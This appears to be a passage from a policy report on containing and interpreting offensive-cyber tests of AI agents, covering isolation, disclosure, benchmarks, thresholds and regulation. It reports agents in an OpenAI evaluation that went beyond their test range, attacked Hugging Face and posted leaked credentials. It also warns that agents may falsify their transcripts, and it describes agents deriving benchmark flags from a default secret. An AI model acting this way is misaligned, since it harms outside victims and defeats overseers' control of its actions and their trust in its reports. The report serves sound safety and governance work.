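| During | Monitor transcripts and network traffic from systems the agents can't reach | Two separate records with matching times |
| During | Pause the run if a serious alert remains unexplained | The alert, the decision, and who made it and when |
| After | Copy the records, then cancel the logins and delete the machines | Protected copies, and proof that the old logins fail |
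| After | Search for out-of-scope actions and notify anyone affected | A list of incidents, near-misses and notifications |
| Before restarting | Repair the cause and repeat the connection tests | New logs showing that the old route and similar ones fail |

After a run, evaluators should save the evidence on a machine before deleting it. OpenAI, for example, preserved the package service's storage when it took the service offline on 5 July. Evaluators should also compare transcripts with network records, because agents may have falsified the transcripts.

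Fully explaining why agents misbehaved can take much longer than the clean-up. METR estimates that an independent investigation into the root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

### What isolation costs

Strict isolation makes a test less like a real attack. A real intruder can look up a newly published flaw, send a phishing email, or try a stolen password on a cloud service. An agent without internet access can do none of these unless the evaluator builds a substitute, so it may fail only because it lacked something a real attacker would have.

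Copies can replace some live services. An evaluator can store software packages and web pages inside the test network, simulate a cloud provider's login system, and use physical devices with controlled connections, as Irregular does. But copies go out of date, and their builders may leave out an unusual link between two services that a real attacker would exploit.

Testing live systems with the owner's consent, as Lin and colleagues did at a university, is more realistic than testing isolated copies, but that consent doesn't cover the owner's email provider or other suppliers. Evaluators could use isolated copies for most runs and save live systems for a few closely supervised ones.

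Choosing safeguards involves less of a trade-off. Even with the refusal filters off, evaluators can keep monitors running and block actions outside the range. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions the agents took in July. A reviewer given the range's boundaries could block those actions without lowering the score for legitimate attacks.

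### Vulnerabilities that tests uncover

A capable agent may find flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. On 6 July, OpenAI reported one such flaw to JFrog, which makes the package service. Two days later, agents exploited a different flaw. OpenAI later reported the other flaws described in its technical report and helped JFrog check the fixes.

Evaluators should plan for such discoveries before the run. A person can reproduce the flaw on a separate system, report it privately and agree with the maker on when to publish the details. Until the maker releases a fix, the transcript needs the same protection as the exploit, because it may contain complete instructions for the attack. Irregular points out that a flaw in a widely used component can affect many systems, so the evaluator may have to coordinate with several companies.

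Tests can also turn up other people's credentials. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. OpenAI had not caused the leak, but the account owners still needed to know about it.

Evaluators have a reason to delay reporting a new flaw, because once it is published it is no longer a fair test of discovery. But the delay leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. Evaluators should report the flaw promptly and, if the task is still useful, keep the old software version as a test of known flaws.

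### Open or private benchmarks

Attackers could use a benchmark to train their own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. A cyber range with an automatic checker supplies the tasks and the scores. Siddik lists CTF-Dojo, for example, as an environment for both training and evaluation. Defenders can use these environments too, but their publishers can't control who downloads them.

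Liu and colleagues released the AgentCyberRange ranges publicly, so outsiders can repeat the results, find broken tasks and test their own defences. Irregular keeps its test suites private to stop models from learning the answers. The suites are not fully private when another company hosts the model, because that company's servers receive the tasks during the test.

Publishing a benchmark's code can also expose its answers. In ExploitGym, the agents calculated the flags from public code, apparently because the setting that generated them still had its default value. Evaluators who use a public benchmark should replace every default secret and check that the answers can't be worked out from published material.

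The danger of releasing a range depends largely on what it contains. A criminal would learn little from a network built around old, well-known flaws, although the automatic checker might save them some work. Flaws without a fix or transcripts of successful attacks would be much more useful to them. A sensible compromise is to publish the range's design, its checker and some tasks based on old flaws, but keep newer tasks private for scoring. The evaluator could share sensitive transcripts with researchers it has vetted. This would allow outside review without releasing the most dangerous material, although a well-funded attacker could still build their own range.

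### What victims are owed

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. The company had to stop the attack without knowing its source, then rebuild servers and replace credentials. Commercial AI filters also blocked its investigators from analysing the attack code. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with the short one from OpenAI, the company responsible.

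In the guidance's defence, it is mainly for testers, and the best way to protect a potential victim is to prevent the attack. It also recommends giving outsiders a way to report incidents and coordinating with anyone affected. Victims can use NIST's separate guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents, whatever the source of the attack.

But voluntary guidance can't force a tester to pay for the damage, and the remedies that Boone describes in California's lawsuit would not compensate Hugging Face either. A law could require testers to notify victims within a fixed number of hours, hand over relevant records and pay for the clean-up. Testers could also arrange emergency access to less restricted models for victims' investigators. Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme, but the next victim may not have time to apply during an attack.

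## Judging what a score says about real attacks

Governments and AI companies run attack tests to help them make decisions, such as whether to release a model or how quickly hospitals should install security updates. A score alone can't justify either decision. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but five more claims would have to be true before its release led to more damage at real organisations:

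1. The model can take over this simulated network.
2. It could take over many real networks of a similar kind.
3. It could do so while defenders were trying to stop it.
4. Attackers can get this model, or another that is just as good.
5. They would use it.
6. The damage would exceed what they already cause with other tools.

AISI has direct evidence only for the first claim. If each of the other five had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 33% chance of being right. Nobody knows the real chances, and even a one-in-three risk of serious damage could justify strong precautions.

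A company deciding how to contain its tests needs less evidence than a government that wants to block a release. The company mainly needs to know what the model can break into, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no criminal had obtained a model. The government also has to show what attackers would do with the model.

### From one simulated network to real ones

Tests on other targets suggest that GPT-6 Astra's skill extends beyond Zero Energy. Irregular ran the model on FrontierCyber, where agents attack real software and devices, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

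| Difficulty group | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular's difficulty estimates may be wrong, or the groups may be too small for these differences to be meaningful. The improvement from one model to the next is more convincing because it appears in all three groups in which either model solved any challenges.

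OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests by experts. GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

These targets are still not a representative sample of company networks, many of which depend on cloud services that Zero Energy lacked.

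There is less evidence about how the models would cope with defenders, because Zero Energy had no security team. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises organisations to look for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, which suggests that agents in real attacks often leave visible signs. Defenders would still have to act on those signs in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took little more than five hours, so a company that checks its alerts only in the morning could be too late. CISA recommends naming in advance the people who may isolate systems during an attack.

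### How soon attackers can get the same capability

Attackers can try to get past the safeguards on a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts designed to get its help with forbidden cyber tasks. The model refused 91.5% of these prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has filters outside the model and looks for misuse afterwards, so not all of the other 8.5% would have led to a successful attack. But an attacker can keep rewording a request, just as they can keep repeating a hijacking attempt.

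Attackers can also wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Once its developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

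AISI measures the gap by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. On 70 small cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because there are few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

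In December, AISI found that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Moonshot released Kimi in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was four or five months.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because the gap may widen after an unusually large advance, such as the one that let GPT-6 Astra solve Zero Energy, or narrow if an open-weight developer catches up quickly. NIST reports that the earlier Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

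The open-weight models are also cheaper to run. In July, a range attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek was less capable on the range, but a criminal looking for poorly protected companies might prefer to make many cheap attempts with it rather than one with a more capable model.

### Attacks with AI so far

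The evidence on whether criminals use these tools changed quickly in late 2026. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that officials still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

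Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, which are scaffolds that let a model carry out stages of an attack. Developers had designed these frameworks for authorised testing, but attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers.

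CISA then announced that it had responded to numerous incidents of this kind at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also lists recent breaches at several federal departments, but their timing does not show that AI caused them.

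These reports are good evidence that attackers use AI agents, but weaker evidence that total harm has increased. If a gang replaces manual work with an agent and attacks the same number of companies, AI-assisted attacks increase but the damage may not. CISA says the frameworks increase the number of organisations attacked, which suggests additional harm. But it has not published a count of victims or an estimate of what the same attackers would have done without AI.

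We also learn little from the attacks about the skills that Zero Energy tests. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and CISA says that the attackers' methods have not changed. Old weaknesses are so common that criminals may not need a model that can break into a hardened network. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

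The main danger for now may therefore be an increase in ordinary attacks. Familiar defences such as prompt software updates, network segmentation and least privilege would prevent many of them, and CISA recommends all three.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It gave access only to organisations that could use the model for defence, through a programme called Project Glasswing that offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

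Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The two sides had partly been discussing different models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show how far ahead the stronger version was.

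The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. At 21 major organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and an organisation that searches ten times as much code may find more flaws with the same tool.

The sceptics' strongest evidence came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

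The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is probably much easier than searching a large program for it.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Mythos Preview may have helped defenders most by raising fewer false alarms and assessing the severity of flaws more accurately. Safeguards or a lack of interest among attackers could explain why no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, so the absence of one was not a good reason to doubt either model's skill.

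Later results have strengthened the case for alarm about what models can do. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in well-protected products. Zero Energy then showed that the same model could also plan a long attack on a network with no planted route. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, failed to do this. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made roughly Mythos 5's level of skill available to anyone who can run Kimi.

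The sceptics have been more accurate about how attackers would use AI. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied on old weaknesses, and AI has also helped defenders find flaws. The Linux kernel project, for example, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Both views lead to similar advice, because a company that installs those fixes promptly is better protected against agents of either kind. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) calls on all organisations to reassess their risk.

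### The thresholds that companies set

AI companies have set capability thresholds to decide in advance when a model needs stronger protections. A model reaches OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, if it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, with no help from a person, in "many" critical systems that are in real use and "hardened" against attack. It also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only "a high level desired goal".

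In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and by September it had decided that the model met that threshold. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below. Besides the expert tests, OpenAI cited a perfect score on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra might have seen the flaws in that benchmark during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

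Constantin reports that AISI's results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy fits the condition about complete attacks quite closely, since the agents received only an objective and had to plan the rest. It provides much less evidence about zero-days in "many" critical systems.

OpenAI does not say in the threshold how many systems count as "many", or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge on FrontierCyber, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so someone who reads the threshold strictly could argue that the model falls short. Treating it as Critical was still the safer decision, because waiting for proof on every kind of system would have delayed the classification until the model could do the most damage.

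Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and added software that monitors the model's reasoning and can stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At OpenAI, a Critical rating therefore leads to stricter conditions but does not by itself prevent a release.

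In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. This threshold is closer to what governments care about, but testers can't measure it with a benchmark alone, because they also have to estimate who would use the model. Testers can check OpenAI's conditions more directly, but a model might meet those and cause little harm if its safeguards work.

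The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. Even so, the company restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, according to Martin. A company can therefore act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders then can't check its decision against a published rule.

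### Turning scores into estimates of harm

A simple risk model multiplies the number of attacks by the share that succeed and the average damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt 50,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $200 million. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $600 million. If defenders also use AI and cut the success rate to 1%, the doubled number of attacks causes the same $200 million in damage.

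A benchmark score can help estimate the success rate of attacks, and the cost per run gives some indication of how many attempts criminals could afford. Neither measures how many people want to attack, how much damage they would do or how quickly defenders would improve. Those figures have to come from crime records and expert judgement.

SaferAI, a research organisation, published nine more detailed models in December 2025, each of which divides an attack into steps. Human experts, and language models asked to answer as experts, estimated how scores on Cybench and BountyBench would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The method makes every assumption visible, so a critic can change one and see how much that affects the result. However, Cybench is saturated, so a formula based on it can't distinguish an AI model from a much more dangerous successor.

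Another problem is choosing the right test for each kind of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes AI that helps a human attacker from AI that attacks by itself. It uses Cybench to measure the help and more realistic environments to measure independent attacks. Using realistic environments for independent attacks makes sense, but RAND's trials with novices showed that an agent's own performance can be far from the help a person gets from AI.

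### An illustration of capability levels and controls

A standards body or regulator could match test results to protections without estimating the harm in dollars. The table illustrates one way to do this, but no authority has adopted it. Each level includes the protections of all lower levels.

| Level and test result | Conditions for release | Containment during tests | Controls that other organisations need |
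|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Solves small hacking tasks but never completes a range | Ordinary misuse filters | An isolated network and separate logins for each run | Least privilege, and a separate identity for each agent |
| 2. Completes a range without defences | Identity checks for users who want fewer filters | Single-use machines and live monitoring | Urgent updates within days, and a divided network |
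| 3. Completes a range with basic automatic defences | Early access for defenders, and monitoring for misuse | Two layers of isolation and an automatic stop | Staff on call at all hours who may isolate machines |
| 4. Completes a hardened range with no planted route | Full attack capability for vetted users only, after an outside review | An independent attempt to break out before the test | Automatic isolation within minutes, and regular attack exercises |

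Based on range results alone, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at level 3 and both Astra models at level 4. A real scheme should also count attacks on real products, because a model might find dangerous zero-days without being able to plan a long intrusion.

One success should be enough to put a model at a level, since attackers can usually try again. Ruling out a level should take more runs, because otherwise a company could keep a model at a low level by testing it only twice. About 30 failures in a row would let a developer claim, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than 10% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per successful run on Zero Energy, 30 attempts would cost about $13,000, which any leading developer can afford.

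The release conditions and containment depend on the model under test, but the controls in the last column depend on the best model that attackers can get. A hospital that uses no AI may still face a criminal with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it needs the level 3 controls now. If open-weight models keep trailing by 4 to 7 months, the hospital has until early 2027 to prepare for level 4. A security standard could refer to these levels, and a separate notice could state the current level. The controls could then be tightened after a new test result by updating the notice, without years of redrafting the standard.

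Open-weight models fit the release column poorly because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw access once the weights are public. A regulator could ask for a delay between testing and publication to give defenders time to prepare. The delay would also postpone benefits such as private hosting and safety research on the weights, and a developer in another country might ignore the request.

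### Auditors and regulators

Outside auditors could check whether a company applies its own thresholds honestly. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will presumably pay the auditors.

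An auditor could ask for every test run, including the failed and excluded ones, and compare the records with the level the company assigned. The auditor could also watch a shutdown drill and confirm that the released product has the safeguards the company promised. Much of this is ordinary audit work, but few accounting firms have the expertise to judge whether a range was hard enough, so an auditor might rely on AISI or a company such as Irregular for that part. Johnson reports that in October US agencies also recommended independent testing.

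The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported. It could run each model on a range with and without safeguards. AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only models without safeguards. Those results are enough to justify strict containment, but to keep a product off the market, the Commission would also need results for the version that customers receive.

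The Commission would have less power over a model that anyone can already download. It could forbid companies in the EU from offering Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service, but criminals could still run their own copies. For such models, test results are more useful as a warning to potential victims. The Commission could publish them with a date by which hospitals, banks and public bodies should strengthen their controls.
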